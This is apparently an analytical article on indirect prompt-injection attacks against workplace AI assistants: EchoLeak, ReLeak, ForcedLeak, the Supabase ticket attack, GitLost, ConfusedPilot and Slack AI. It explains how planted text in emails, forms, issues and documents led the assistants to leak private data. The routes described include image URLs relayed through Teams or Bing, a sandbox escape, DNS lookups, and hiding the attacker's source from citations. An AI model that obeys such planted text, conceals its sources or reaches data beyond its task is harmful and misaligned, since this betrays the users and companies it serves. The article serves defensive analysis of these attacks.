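Once Copilot had retrieved the email, the attacker's instructions were in the same context as whatever else Copilot had fetched for the employee. They told the reader to take the most sensitive information available and put it into a web address. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source directs the model to use trusted data unrelated to that text. The permission check did not help because Copilot was acting with the employee's permissions.

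Suppose Copilot writes a link to an attacker's website, and the address ends in a customer's account number. The attacker gets the number only if a computer requests that address, for example when someone follows the link, because the attacker's server then records the full address. To prevent such leaks, Microsoft had Copilot remove links to outside sites from its answers. But the filter recognised only the usual way of writing a link in Markdown, the notation Copilot uses to format its answers. Markdown also allows the address to go on a separate line, and the filter missed links written that way.

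The employee still had to click the link, so the researchers had Copilot produce an image instead. A browser requests images as soon as it displays a page, so showing the answer was enough to send the request.

Microsoft allowed the browser to load images on Copilot's page only from certain sites, using a standard web protection called a content security policy. The attacker's site was not on the list, but several of Microsoft's own services were. The researchers searched these for one that would fetch an outside address on request. A SharePoint function did, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found a Teams function that needed no invitation. The browser requested an image from Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams passed the request to the attacker's server with the private data in the address.

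Copilot normally cites the documents behind its answer, and a citation of the attacker's email might have made the employee suspicious. The attacker wrote that the "recipient" should never refer to the email, for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of the list of sources. Reddy and Gujral observe that the victim would have seen, at most, what appeared to be a broken image.

The attack could reach anything in the model's context, but not all of the company's storage at once. That context could include earlier messages in the chat, files that Copilot had fetched, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. How much the attack took depended on the question that triggered it.

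### The response to EchoLeak

According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Aim Labs found and reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft released partial fixes in April, and it finished the fix on its own servers in May. Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), a copy of the catalogue entry, shows that Microsoft reserved the entry's number on 9 April and published the entry on 11 June, the day Aim Labs disclosed the flaw publicly. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft stated that nobody had exploited it and that customers did not need to take any action.

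EchoLeak is often described as the first real-world attack of its kind. Its target was a commercial product in wide use, but the attackers were researchers. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on "various topics" but gives no success rate, so outsiders cannot tell what share of employees the attack would have worked on. Aim Security also sold protection against such attacks, but the flaw itself is not in doubt, since Microsoft acknowledged and repaired it.

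Ravia also wrote that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. If so, a company could not have kept outside email out of Copilot's corpus just by changing a setting. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's patches added options to keep Copilot from using external communications in certain contexts.

Their first recommendation is to separate outside text from inside text in the context, for example by wrapping outside email in special tags and telling the model never to obey anything inside them. They believe that a hard separation could have blocked EchoLeak. Tags alone would be a weak form of separation, because Ye and colleagues found that style outweighs tags, and the EchoLeak email was written like an ordinary business message.

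### ReLeak: the same way in, three new ways out

On 3 December 2026, a year and a half after EchoLeak, the same team disclosed three more attacks. Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the team now works as Cato AI Labs. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes the three as zero-click attacks that use emails to steal data.

All three attacks begin as EchoLeak did. The attacker sends an email, the employee leaves it unread, and Copilot retrieves it while handling an ordinary request. The injection filter also failed in much the same way. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* reports that Copilot did not carry out blunt commands but accepted instructions that looked like legitimate requests. The attacks differ in how the data got out.

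One attack again used images, but with Bing instead of Teams. Copilot put private data into an image address, the browser loaded the image, and Bing passed the request to the attacker's server.

Another attack used Copilot's ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF documents and save them to OneDrive or SharePoint. The attacker's instructions made Copilot put a link containing private data into such a document. Microsoft's background software then processed the new file and followed the link. Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) reports that in Cato's tests the resulting requests arrived between one and eight minutes after the chat had ended, even though nobody had opened the file. Neither closing the chat window nor filtering only the answer on the screen would have helped.

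The last one used Copilot's ability to write and run short programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. Copilot runs them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that, according to Microsoft's documentation, lets no network traffic in or out. The researchers got around the isolation, and a program that Copilot ran sent the data directly to an outside server. Microsoft first scored this flaw at 7.4 and later raised the score to 8.6, according to Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*. Lahav (2026), in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, had shown in August that a malicious document could also lead to an escape from the sandbox.

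| Attack | Catalogue number | Where the private data went | What sent it out | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | CVE-2025-32711 | Image address, by way of Teams | Browser displaying the answer | May 2025 |
| ReLeak, code | CVE-2026-78501 | Direct connection to a server | Program running in the sandbox | 17 September 2026 |
| ReLeak, files | CVE-2026-124132 | Link in a saved document | Microsoft's background processing | 11 November 2026 |
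| ReLeak, images | CVE-2026-124115 | Image address, by way of Bing | Browser displaying the answer | 15 November 2026 |

Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so each repair took between 4 and 16 weeks, compared with about four months for EchoLeak. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft again made the changes on its own servers and that its advisory lists no action for customers to take.

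Cato knows of no customers affected by the attacks and no use of them outside its tests. This is somewhat reassuring, but Cato can report only what it has come across, and victims would have had little to notice. Microsoft runs the servers that relayed the requests, so it is much better placed to look for traces.

### What had changed in eighteen months

Microsoft had closed the gaps behind EchoLeak and changed its defences in other ways, but it had also given Copilot new abilities. Each was a possible way to get data out, a lesson Faisal also draws. In 2025 the researchers had to get data out through the text of an answer, because Copilot could do little else. By the summer of 2026 it could also save files and run programs, and both became ways to get data out.

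Meanwhile, other researchers kept finding ways to get data out. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, described a flaw in Copilot Cowork, a version that acts on the user's behalf. Cowork could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval, and images in those messages could leak data once the user opened them. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes a way to leak data through fonts, which browsers also load from the web. Microsoft's list of permitted sites was even looser for fonts than for images.

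The Bing exit is the most telling of these because it was hardly new. Bing was already on the list of permitted sites that Ravia published in 2025. In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a one-click method of stealing emails, meeting details and login codes through Copilot (Taler, 2026, *SearchLeak*). Antipov points out that it used a similar channel through Bing. Microsoft declared SearchLeak fully mitigated in its advisory, but within weeks Cato reported another leak through Bing, and its repair was the last of the three ReLeak repairs. Microsoft most likely repaired the specific chain and left in place the broader arrangement, in which a trusted service fetches addresses for others, but the public accounts don't settle this.

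Such gaps have also become easier to find. Cato's researchers directed a group of AI agents that wrote test cases, studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. The researcher behind the font attack found it by using Copilot itself to look for weaknesses. Attackers can do the same, so relying on nobody noticing an obscure function in Teams or Bing is a weaker defence than it was in 2025.

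Cato's verdict, which Faisal quotes, is that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells security products, and the same team wrote both disclosures, so one might expect it to stress continuity. The record supports the verdict on how the attack gets in, since an email from a stranger still reached the model in the same context as private data, and polite phrasing still got it through the filter. Cato's agents had to work around refusals, which suggests that Copilot resisted some attempts, but without success rates for either year there is no way to measure whether it had become harder to manipulate.

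### Would leaving out external email have stopped the attacks?

If Copilot had never retrieved items from senders outside the organisation, EchoLeak and all three versions of ReLeak would have failed. Each depended on Copilot retrieving an outsider's email, and none needed help from anyone inside. This rule would have required no knowledge of Teams, Bing, background processing or the sandbox. Its main advantage over repairing those exits one at a time is that it would have worked before anyone had discovered them.

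Willison (2025) explained EchoLeak as a case of the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. An assistant for office work needs access to private data. Microsoft has concentrated on blocking the ways to send data out, and the table above shows how many there can be. Outside email is a single route for malicious text to get in, and software can usually recognise it from the sender's address.

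Even if the attacks fail in the form demonstrated, Copilot may still be unsafe. An attacker who knew about the rule would look for outside text that doesn't arrive under an outside sender's name, which is common in offices.

Replies and forwards are the most common case. An employee forwards a supplier's email to a colleague with the words "Can you deal with this?" The new message has an internal sender but contains the supplier's whole text, so a rule that checks only the sender lets it through. Mail programs often mark quoted text, which the indexing software could then drop, but this fails when somebody copies and pastes the text instead.

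Outside text can also enter the index through shared files. An employee may save an attachment to SharePoint, where the system may record the employee as its creator. A partner company with access to a shared folder may add documents directly. Reddy and Gujral describe an attacker who can send documents as well as email. Calendar invitations are another possible route, since an outsider can usually send one and Copilot searches meetings too. According to reports in December 2025, GeminiJack, a similar flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise, let attackers in through shared files and calendar invitations. If those reports are right, restricting email alone would not have stopped the attack, and the restriction would have had to cover every kind of item the assistant could search.

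Copilot's own output is also a problem. The messages that Copilot Cowork sent to the user's inbox would count as internal mail, whatever had prompted them. Instructions that copy themselves from one Word file into the next would also count as internal, because an employee's account creates the new file.

Finally, a rule that excludes outside email can fail. In early 2026, Copilot picked up messages in employees' sent and draft folders despite confidentiality labels that should have excluded them. Microsoft blamed a code error and began rolling out a fix in February, Windows Central reported. A rule for outside email would depend on the same sort of filtering. The failure is only a weak argument against such a rule, since one that fails for a few weeks still protects for the rest of the year, but a company should test the rule by sending itself a harmless message from outside and asking Copilot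 about it.

### What employees would lose

For some jobs the loss would be small. A person who uses Copilot mainly to look up the travel policy or find last month's minutes rarely needs email from outside the company. People in sales, purchasing, recruitment or customer service mostly want to search outside email.

They would also lose accuracy, which is harder to notice. Suppose a buyer at a furniture shop asks when the next delivery of mattresses will arrive. On Monday a colleague wrote in Teams that it would come on Thursday, but on Tuesday the supplier emailed to say it would be a week late. With outside email excluded, Copilot finds only the colleague's message and answers "Thursday". The answer is wrong, but it has a source, and nothing suggests to the buyer that a better one exists. An assistant with this restriction should at least tell the user that it has not searched external mail.

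If Copilot cannot read the supplier's email, the buyer may work around the restriction by pasting the email into the chat or saving it in a shared document. A saved copy looks internal and exposes everyone whose question retrieves it, whereas pasting the email into the chat exposes only one conversation.

A gentler version of the rule would leave outside email out of Copilot's general searches but let an employee pick one message and ask about it. An attacker would then gain nothing by covering 20 subjects and waiting, because the employee would have to choose the attacker's email. For the same reason, Ravia counts it as a weakness of earlier attacks that the user had to point the assistant at the hostile document. The chat about the chosen message should be new and contain nothing else, because EchoLeak could also take data from earlier messages in the chat. Copilot could still summarise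 the supplier's email, but it could not compare it with the contract in SharePoint.

Admitting only email from approved senders would be more convenient, and it would keep out complete strangers, the kind of attacker assumed in these demonstrations. It would do much less against a criminal who has taken over a supplier's mailbox and can reply in a conversation the buyer already trusts.

Copilot could instead keep reading everything but lose the ability to load images, write links, save files or run code whenever its context contains outside text. The buyer would still get a correct answer. Microsoft would have to track which text came from outside and enforce the limit on every way data can leave, including any it adds later. Research designs such as CaMeL and FIDES try to do this systematically. Customers can't add this to Copilot themselves, but they can decide which employees get an assistant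 that searches their mail. Excluding someone who gets most of their mail from strangers and whose files include the payroll is probably worth the inconvenience.

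## Salesforce, Supabase and GitHub: database records that outsiders fill in

A company that keeps outside email away from its assistant may still let the assistant read its customer database. Outsiders fill in many database records through sales forms, support tickets and bug reports, which usually have at least one field for prose. Databases still seem safer than mailboxes because they mostly contain dates, amounts and codes. Between July 2025 and September 2026, security researchers showed that text in the prose fields could make AI agents give away private data held on Supabase, Salesforce and GitHub.

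### How much fits in a field

A structured record is a database row whose fields have fixed types. The database rejects anything of the wrong type, so an attacker who controls a date field can choose only which date the model receives.

Bits roughly measure how much information a field can hold. A field with n permitted values holds at most log₂ n bits, so a status field with eight permitted values, such as "new" and "awaiting customer", holds at most 3 bits. An attacker who could set it could only choose among eight phrases that the company wrote, none of which is an instruction to the model. A date within the past ten years holds about 12 bits, and an amount of up to £10,000 in whole pence holds about 20. One character from an English keyboard holds between 6 and 7 bits, so the amount holds about as much information as three characters of text. A field of 42,000 characters, like the one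 in the Salesforce attack, holds about 276,000 bits, enough for about 7,000 English words.

This measure limits how many different messages an attacker can send, but not how much harm one message can do. If a shop's software pays out whenever the status is "refund approved", an attacker who can set that status can get money, so only staff should be able to set it.

The system also has to enforce each field's type. A column called "amount" will accept a whole paragraph if the database stores it as text. A drop-down menu on a web page doesn't protect a field by itself, because an attacker can send data straight to the server without using the menu. The server has to check that the value is one of the menu's options.

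Here is how this might work for one support ticket at the furniture shop:

| Field | Who fills it in | What it can hold | Give it to the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket number | Software | A whole number | Yes |
| Date opened | Software | A date | Yes |
| Status | Staff | One of eight values | Yes |
| Product code | Customer, from a menu | A code in the shop's catalogue | Yes, once the server has checked it |
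| Refund requested | Customer | An amount up to the price paid | Yes, as the customer's claim |
| Name | Customer | Up to 80 characters | No |
| Email address | Customer | Up to 80 characters | No |
| Description | Customer | Any prose | No |
| File name of a photo | Customer | Almost any short text | No |
| Staff note | Staff | Any prose | Only if staff never paste in customers' words |

Even the name and email address can carry an injected instruction, because a name field usually accepts any short phrase and the part of an email address before the @ sign can spell out words. The assistant can still greet the customer by name without the model seeing the name. The model writes a placeholder, and ordinary software replaces it with the name afterward.

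The staff note is the easiest field to mistake for trusted text. Only employees can write in it, but they often copy in what a customer told them, which creates the same problem as a forwarded email.

A safe field can also link to an unsafe one. The product code points to a row in the catalogue, and if the program fetches that row too, the model may receive a description that the manufacturer wrote. The developer therefore has to check every field a query returns, including fields from linked tables.

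### ForcedLeak: a sales enquiry

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to keep records of their customers and potential customers. Its Agentforce platform lets companies build AI agents that work with those records. Another feature, Web-to-Lead, turns each enquiry from a form on a company's public website into a new record, called a lead, so anyone who fills in the form writes directly into the company's database.

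Noma Security found that an enquiry could make Agentforce reveal the details of other leads. It called the flaw ForcedLeak, reported it to Salesforce on 28 July 2025 and published it on 25 September. The researchers first asked Agentforce questions unrelated to sales, such as what colour red and yellow make, and it answered. They then looked for a form field with enough room for their instructions and chose the description. Noma's report, which Nytro (2025) reposted on a forum in *ForcedLeak*, gives that field's limit as 42,000 characters, compared with 40 for a first name or a company and 80 for a last name or an email address.

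They then played an employee who asks Agentforce to check the new lead and answer its questions. This request helped the attacker because the employee named the lead, so the planted text did not have to compete with other records for a place in the context. The employee also asked the agent to act on what the lead had written, and the attacker's instructions were phrased as further questions. A model that always treated the description only as information could not have done what the employee wanted.

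The task concerned one lead, but the agent had permission to search the others. It looked up their email addresses and put them into an image URL, a method similar to EchoLeak's. Salesforce allowed images only from listed sites, but the registration of one listed domain had lapsed, and The Hacker News (2025) reports that it was on sale for as little as $5. The researchers bought it and received the data. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that the flaw's severity score was raised from 9.1 to 9.4 out of 10.

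Salesforce recovered the domain and, on 8 September, began blocking its agents from sending output to addresses not on a trusted list. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* notes that administrators had to list every outside site their agents legitimately used or risk disruption. Salesforce declined to tell The Register (2025) whether anyone had abused the flaw.

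These repairs closed the route for sending data out, but outsiders could still submit instructions through Web-to-Lead. A year later another security team, Zenity Labs, disclosed a set of Agentforce flaws called SalesBleed. 三村 (2026) reports in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* that the attack again began with Web-to-Lead, needed no click from the user, and could also make Agentforce post phishing messages in a company's Slack channels. Salesforce has since fixed these flaws too.

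*Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the data left through the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to find the server behind a website's name. An attacker can run the server that answers these lookups for a domain they own. If the agent's software looks up a name under that domain that contains private data, the attacker receives the data even if no connection to the website follows. A rule about which sites an agent may contact can miss this because the lookup happens before the contact.

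Keeping the description away from the agent would have stopped ForcedLeak as Noma demonstrated it. Noma judged the four shorter fields "too limited" for its own instructions, which ran to several steps. But together those fields hold 240 characters, or about 40 words, and the agent may read them one after another. The attack on Bunq's assistant fitted into a payment description, which banks usually keep short. A company that drops only the longest field makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

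### Supabase: a support ticket and an all-powerful key

Supabase hosts databases for software developers. In July 2025 the security company General Analysis demonstrated an attack on a developer who had connected an AI coding assistant, Cursor, to a Supabase database. The attack needed no outside website to receive the stolen data, because the attacker could collect it from the same database.

The researchers built a typical customer support system for the test. Customers wrote messages in tickets, and support staff read and answered them. The database also had a table of secret access tokens, which neither group could read. An attacker, posing as a customer, submitted a ticket containing instructions for the coding assistant.

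The attack took effect when the developer asked the assistant to show the latest open tickets. The assistant ran a query that returned the attacker's message, then followed the instructions in it. It read the table of tokens and added the contents to the ticket as a new message. The attacker could then read them by viewing the ticket again, as any customer could.

Supabase databases can use row-level security, which checks whether each account may read or change each row. The assistant could leak the tokens because it had connected with a service key, a credential that bypasses those checks. Support staff read hostile tickets every day but cannot leak the tokens because their accounts do not have access to them.

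Supabase recommends running such assistants in its read-only mode, which would have stopped this attack at its last step. It also advises developers not to connect assistants to live customer data, and it added a warning to query results that tells the model not to follow instructions in them. The warning is the weakest of these measures because it is only more text in the prompt, and the model may not follow it. Read-only mode blocks writes to the database, but an assistant with another way to send data out, such as a tool that posts to websites, could still leak what it reads.

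This demonstration used invented data, and the developer in the scenario had carelessly given the assistant a key that could read everything. That is an easy choice to make, because it saves a developer from working out which tables the assistant needs.

### GitLost: an issue that anyone can open

GitHub stores code in public or private repositories. Any GitHub user can report a problem with a public repository by opening an "issue". An issue is also a database record. Its number, date and status leave little room for text, but its title and body are free text.

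In February 2026 GitHub began previewing Agentic Workflows, which let a team describe a task in plain English and have an AI agent carry it out in response to an event in the repository. In the report *GitLost*, published by Noma on 6 July 2026, Levi tested a workflow that started whenever someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body and replied with a public comment.

The researchers wrote an issue that looked like a sales executive's note with follow-up questions, including one about the contents of a file in a private repository. The agent fetched the file and posted its contents publicly. mcp.directory's *GitLost*, an analysis of the published test, shows that the file held only a line or so of test text and that the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from 2026. The model's age therefore does not explain the result, though it might explain the results of the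 older experiments on GPT-4o.

Levi calls the attacker unauthenticated, which is slightly overstated because opening an issue requires an ordinary GitHub account. The attacker also needs a person or an automatic rule to assign the issue. Levi reports that the attack also worked with other triggers.

GitHub had planned for this kind of attack. In March, GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) warned that a manipulated agent might hide secrets in public issues and comments, and described how the agent runs in an isolated container behind a firewall. The firewall did not stop this attack because the data left in the comment that the agent was supposed to write. The workflow's rules limited the agent to adding a comment but, as mcp.directory points out, did not restrict the comment's contents.

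GitHub also had safeguards against suspicious requests and outputs. Levi tried several wordings and reports that one linking word got the request past them by making it look like a continuation of the task. Luck may have helped, given the repeated attempts, but an attacker can also try many times, and opening issues is free.

Several developers objected that the researchers had caused the leak themselves. The workflow's own settings let it read only the public repository it ran in. It could read the private one because the researchers had supplied a separate access token that covered both, although GitHub's documentation advises against such broad access. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) also calls the agent misconfigured in its title. The objection is right about this test, because with a narrower token the same issue would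 have revealed nothing private. It is less convincing as a reason to dismiss the risk because, as mcp.directory argues, some real organisations probably use one broad token for convenience, though nobody has published a count.

GitHub did not change its code in response. Noma suggested adding a warning to the documentation, which GitHub had not done when The Next Web published *‘GitLost’*. A later Kiteworks newsletter, *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, reports that GitHub did update its documentation. *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) reports that, as of September, nobody had confirmed a real attack using the method.

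Willison had already described a similar attack in May 2025. A user asked Claude to look at the issues in a public repository, and one of the issues led it to publish the names of the user's private repositories. In the 2026 test, no user had to ask the agent to start. *GitInject* (2026) examines other agents that start work on an outsider's contribution without anyone's approval, and lists more of the text they read, including proposed code changes and comments in other people's software.

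### Filtering by author

GitHub has a tool that gives an agent something close to a closed corpus. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes how the tool assigns each item a trust level before the agent can read it. Code that a maintainer has merged into the project ranks highest, followed by anything written by the project's owners, members and collaborators, then text from outside contributors, and then text from people with no history in the project. The team sets a minimum level, and the agent never receives anything below it.

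A team that admits only text from its own members should be safe from a stranger's issue. But the agent's job in Levi's test was to answer issues, and this setting stopped it from answering any from the public. A maintainer can approve a stranger's issue by adding a label, which lets the agent answer it but takes the maintainer's time. Teams can also count a maintainer's thumbs-up as approval. That seems risky, because people use a thumbs-up to thank someone for a comment, often without reading it as closely as they would an instruction to a machine.

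The filter also treats everything in a private repository as approved, which repeats the mistake of judging a text by where it is stored. If an employee copies a customer's complaint into a private issue, the filter treats the customer's words as approved too. GitHub Next acknowledges that the filter accepts whatever appears under a maintainer's account, even if an attacker has taken the account over, and that it does not stop an agent from carrying data from one repository to another.

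### Giving the model less text

The surest remedy is to leave free-text fields out of everything the model receives, since the planted text in all three attacks was in such a field. This limits which questions an assistant can answer. It can use typed fields alone to work out how many mattress refunds are waiting and for how long, but not why customers are returning the mattresses, because they explain that in the description.

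A category field recovers part of the loss. A staff member reads the description and chooses one of eight reasons, such as "damaged in delivery", and the model receives only that choice. An isolated model with no tools could choose instead. An attacker might trick it into choosing the wrong reason, but could still pass on only three bits of information, enough to select one of the eight reasons. The shop will lose any information the list doesn't cover. If twenty customers report that a new mattress smells of petrol, all twenty tickets may end up under "other".

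The restriction has to operate outside the model. In the Supabase test, the assistant wrote its own database queries, so it could have read the description column even if instructed not to. PostgreSQL, the database software Supabase uses, can limit an account to certain columns of a table. An assistant whose account lacks access to the description column cannot fetch it, whatever the ticket says, unless it has other credentials that allow it.

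Returning only totals is stricter still. The developer writes a fixed set of queries, such as "count open tickets by product", and the model can choose among them but receives only numbers and product codes. This also protects customers' privacy better than sending whole records. But totals don't help an employee who needs to deal with a particular ticket, and a careless query can still return text written by outsiders. For example, counting tickets by company name returns every name that a stranger typed into the form.

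### Whose permissions should the agent have?

Row-level permissions don't remove the injected text, but they limit the data the agent can reach if it follows the instructions in that text. They would have stopped the Supabase attack if the assistant had had the same access as the support staff. They would have done little against ForcedLeak if the agent had had the same access as the employee, who could probably read all the leads anyway. Copilot's permission check failed to stop EchoLeak for the same reason.

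A stricter rule would give the agent no more access than the person who wrote the text it is working on. mcp.directory quotes a commenter on GitLost who proposed roughly this. A stranger who opens an issue can read only public repositories, so the agent that answers it should be able to read only those. Someone who fills in a sales form can't read any leads, so the agent handling the enquiry should have access only to that record and the company's public information. The agent could then do very little damage to other customers' privacy, even if it followed every instruction in the form.

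The drawback is that the agent loses the context that makes it useful to staff. It cannot check whether the person is already a customer or what the company charged a similar buyer last month. This hardly matters for a first reply to an enquiry. A salesperson preparing for a negotiation would want both facts, and could look them up in a separate session that does not include the enquiry's text.

Narrow permissions help even when nobody plants instructions. Deeba Ahmed (2026), in *AI Workflow Flaw Could Let Attackers Access Sensitive Data by Simply Asking*, reports another finding by Noma, that users could get internal data from a workflow that had more access than they did, without any prompt injection. Filters for hostile instructions cannot prevent this.

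### Checking text when it arrives

Among other things, Noma advised Salesforce customers to check what people enter into forms. It is easy to make a phone number field reject letters, or to limit descriptions to 500 characters instead of 42,000 (about 7,000 words). Few customers need the longer limit to ask about a product, but an instruction can still fit in 500 characters.

Recognising hostile wording with software is harder, because someone who writes "please ignore my previous message" on a support form usually means just that. The three-layer system that Ahmed and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless inputs. At that rate, a shop with 1,000 genuine tickets a week would hold back 48, and someone would have to read them.

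Attackers can also keep trying. The system let 11.3% of attacks succeed. If each attempt independently had that chance, an attacker who sent 20 tickets would succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.113)²⁰ ≈ 0.91.

Attempts are not fully independent, since a filter that catches one message will probably catch similar ones. But attackers who learn from their failures may do better than chance, and a public form lets them keep trying for as long as they like. Limiting the number of submissions helps a little.

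Checks at entry also miss text that is already in the database and records that arrive by another route, such as a spreadsheet of contacts from a trade fair. Planted text can stay in a record for months before an employee asks about it, so Noma also recommended searching existing leads for suspicious entries.

### A valid value can still be false

None of these checks verifies that a customer is telling the truth. If someone claims a £250 refund on a mattress that cost £250, the amount has the right type and falls within the permitted range, whether or not the mattress was damaged. They could also give a false delivery date to stay within the returns period. The record would pass the checks, and the claim may appear as fact in the model's output.

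三村 (2026), in *AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能*, reports that the security company Forcepoint tested something similar with email. Its researchers wrote fake email conversations with no hidden text and no instructions to an AI, and ran 60 tests under six conditions. The AI's summaries could include false amounts and dates from the conversations. Those amounts and dates would have passed every format check if a program had first extracted them into typed fields.

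Totals can mislead in the same way. A competitor who submits 50 false complaints about one mattress can raise the mattress's count from 14 to 64, and an assistant that receives only the total cannot notice that the false complaints all sound alike. Requiring a genuine order number with each ticket would make this much more expensive, because the competitor would have to buy 50 mattresses or obtain other people's order numbers.

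The best protection is a second record from somebody with no reason to lie. The shop can take the delivery date from the courier's system instead of the customer's form, and the price from its own till. For some facts, such as whether a mattress arrived torn, the shop has only the customer's word. The database should then record who supplied the value, and the assistant should say so in its answer, because an employee who reads "the customer reports damage" may make a different decision about the refund than one who reads "the mattress was damaged".

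## ConfusedPilot and Slack AI: text written by colleagues

Suppose the furniture shop's assistant stops reading outside email, web forms and customers' descriptions, and searches only documents and messages that staff have written. The attacks on Copilot, Salesforce, Supabase and GitHub all began with an outsider, so this rule would have stopped them as demonstrated. But any employee can still write to the corpus, and in August 2024 two groups of researchers showed what a hostile colleague could do with that access.

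### A false sales report

In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested Microsoft 365 Copilot on documents in SharePoint, where many companies keep their shared files. The team came from the University of Texas at Austin. Its leader also runs a security company, Symmetry Systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New ConfusedPilot Attack Targets AI Systems with Data Poisoning*.

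ConfusedPilot explains the attack with an invented clothing company. Alice, a regional sales manager, writes an accurate report that sales of fleece jackets have risen. Eve, a saleswoman in Alice's division, writes a false report that they have fallen and shares it with Alice and with Bob, the sales director. Bob then asks Copilot how the jackets are selling.

When Eve first added the false report, Copilot described both her report and Alice's and linked to each, so Bob could see that they conflicted. Eve then added a sentence claiming that her report overrode all others, and Copilot gave Bob only her version, wherever in the report she put the sentence. When she also asked readers not to cite the document, for privacy reasons, the link to it disappeared. A further sentence marking the contents as confidential made Copilot refuse to answer the question, although Alice's report was still available.

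Eve did not need permission to edit Alice's report or to read Bob's other files. She needed the extra sentence only because Alice's report contradicted hers. If Alice had not yet written a report, Eve's false report would probably have worked without that sentence.

ConfusedPilot reports how quickly the attacks took effect but gives no success rates. Copilot's answers changed after 74 seconds with 100 genuine documents on the subject and one false one, and after 336 seconds with 500 genuine documents and five false ones. An editor who reviews new documents weekly would therefore be too late, unless the system keeps documents out of the index until the review. Microsoft has changed Copilot's defences since 2024, so the same sentences may no longer work.

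### After the report was deleted

Copilot searches an index, which holds its own copy of each document's text. When the attacker deleted the false report, Copilot kept using it for about 42 seconds and cited it with a dead link. When the attacker kept the file and removed only the false text, the effect lasted about 74 seconds. Genuine information lasted longer, for 164 and 183 seconds. RoyChowdhury and colleagues point out that this delay could expose a confidential file that someone shares by mistake, even if they correct the mistake before anyone opens it.

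These periods are short, and an attacker who relied on them would have to know when Bob was going to ask. The danger lasts longer if Bob copies the false figures into his own report. Deleting Eve's report does not remove Bob's, which has a more senior author and which Copilot can retrieve for other people. An assistant that writes documents can also copy the figures itself. A company that finds a planted document therefore also has to look for later documents that drew on it.

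RoyChowdhury and colleagues suggest scanning retrieved documents for hostile instructions, but acknowledge the usual weaknesses of such filters. They also consider giving the model separate inputs for instructions and data, but note that people sometimes want the model to follow a document, for example when they ask it to summarise sales according to the company's own guide. Updating the index after every change would end the problem with deleted files, but it would require more computing and slow down answers.

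A simpler measure would have worked in the ConfusedPilot example. If Copilot had taken sales figures only from a folder that no one but Alice and a deputy could write to, Eve's report would not have reached Bob's answer.

### Slack AI: one public message, one private one

Slack is a workplace chat program. Every member of a company's workspace can search its public channels, but only invited members can read a private channel. In 2024, Slack's assistant, Slack AI, answered questions using any message the person asking was allowed to read, including messages in public channels they had never joined.

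PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes how an attacker could exploit this. A developer keeps an API key (a password that one program uses to access another) in a private channel with no other members. The attacker creates a public channel, also with no other members, and posts a message there with instructions about the key. When the developer asks Slack AI for the key, it retrieves both messages. It then follows the attacker's instructions and shows an error notice with a link for logging in again. The link's address contains the key, so clicking the link sends the key to the attacker's server.

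The attacker could never read the private channel. Slack AI combined the two messages because the developer was allowed to read both. Its citations were an unreliable way to trace the attack. The answer cited only the developer's own channel, and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results. In a second test, Slack AI inserted a fraudulent link into a summary of a colleague's messages, but did cite the attacker's channel.

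PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI products, reported the problem on 14 August. Five days later, Slack called the evidence insufficient because any member can search messages in public channels, and added, "This is intended behavior". Slack was right about who could read the attacker's message, but it did not address what that message could make Slack AI do with someone else's message.

PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack released a patch the same day. In a statement the next day, Slack (2024) described the circumstances as "very limited and specific", because the attacker needed an account in the same workspace. Slack reported no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data, and did not explain in the statement what the patch changed.

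On the day of the original report, Slack AI also began to search uploaded files and connected drives. PromptArmor had finished its tests by then, but thought it highly likely that a hostile PDF would also work if an employee downloaded it and uploaded it to Slack. In that case the attacker would not need an account.

### Permission to read and permission to write

Both assistants applied the usual rule, stated for Copilot in Microsoft's *Get your organization's site permissions baseline with the snapshot report*, that the assistant "respects existing permissions". As EchoLeak showed, this rule limits what an employee can learn from the assistant, but not who can influence the answer.

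Let R(u) be the set of documents that user u may read, and W(d) the set of people who can write to document d. The assistant retrieves only from R(u), so the people who can influence its answers to u are

I(u) = ⋃ W(d), taken over every document d in R(u).

This set contains everyone who can write to at least one document that u may read. Suppose the furniture shop has 40 staff. A driver can read the handbook, which two people edit, and the delivery schedule, which three others edit, so five people can influence the driver's answers. The owner can read everything, including a folder where all the staff leave notes, so all 40 can influence the owner's answers. Giving someone access to more documents can increase this number but never reduce it. The owner's assistant also has access to the most private data, so the users who could lose the most tend to be exposed to the most writers.

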